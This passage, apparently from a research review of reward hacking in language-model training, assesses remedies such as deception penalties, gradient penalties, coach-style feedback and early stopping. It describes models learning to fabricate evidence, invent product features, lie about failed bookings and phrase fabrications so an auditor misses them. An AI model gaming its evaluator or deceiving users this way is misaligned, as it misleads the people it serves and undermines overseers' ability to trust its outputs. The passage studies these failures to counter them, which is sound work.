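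The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortions of fact, possibly in part because of its design. It counts all false information as a single strategy, so fabrications after the first don't increase the penalty.

The reductions may also be somewhat overstated, because the same auditor model imposed the penalties and measured the results. A prosecutor that had learned to phrase its fabrications in ways this auditor missed would look honest. A different auditor or human readers would give a better test.

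In RFT with graded scores, a developer could subtract the penalty from each response's score before picking the best one. If the evaluator only answers yes or no, there is no score to subtract from, so the penalty can only be used to reject a response.

Wei and colleagues also tried to make the models better at spotting fabrications by training them, alongside GRPO, to label statements about each case as true or false. The statements included real evidence, paraphrases of it, altered versions and the models' own fabrications. Accuracy on the models' own fabrications became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies hardly changed. The penalties reduced misaligned strategies but did not improve detection much. A prosecutor that can recognize a false claim will still make it if the juror rewards it. Better detection is more useful in the evaluator or the filter, where it can change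 which arguments succeed.

### Gentler optimization and fewer rounds

Some remedies leave the evaluator unchanged and try to keep the model from learning to exploit its mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues penalize large gradients, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. They argue that exploits often depend on narrow quirks, such as a particular format that confuses a judge, and that these produce sharp peaks in the reward. In their mathematics experiment, the penalty kept the model from learning to fool the judge.

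This probably wouldn't help with shoppers who reliably like invented features, because almost any attractive lie earns a high reward from them, so the high rewards cover a broad region rather than a narrow peak. The researchers say they haven't shown that the method avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong.

*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the evaluator's score with written advice. A copy of the model reads the advice, and training moves the original model towards what the copy would write. This gave smaller gains on the training prompts than GRPO with scores from the same evaluator, but larger gains on new prompts, which suggests less over-optimization. The study measured general quality but not deception. If an evaluator favours exaggerated pitches, its advice would presumably encourage exaggeration too.

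The simplest option is to run fewer rounds. With an acceptance ratio of 1.2, a 2% share of false pitches stays below 4% for three rounds, but with a ratio of 3.5, a 5% share of lies about failed bookings more than triples in one round. Stopping early works when the evaluator accepts misaligned outputs only slightly more often than aligned ones, so a developer has to measure the ratio to know whether this option will work.

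The stopping rule shouldn't rely on the evaluator's approval, which usually keeps rising as the exploit spreads. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs on the training prompts, since general benchmarks didn't detect most of the harm. A model judge could do this inspection for the therapy and political chatbots, but it often missed the subtler behaviour of the booking and risky-advice chatbots.
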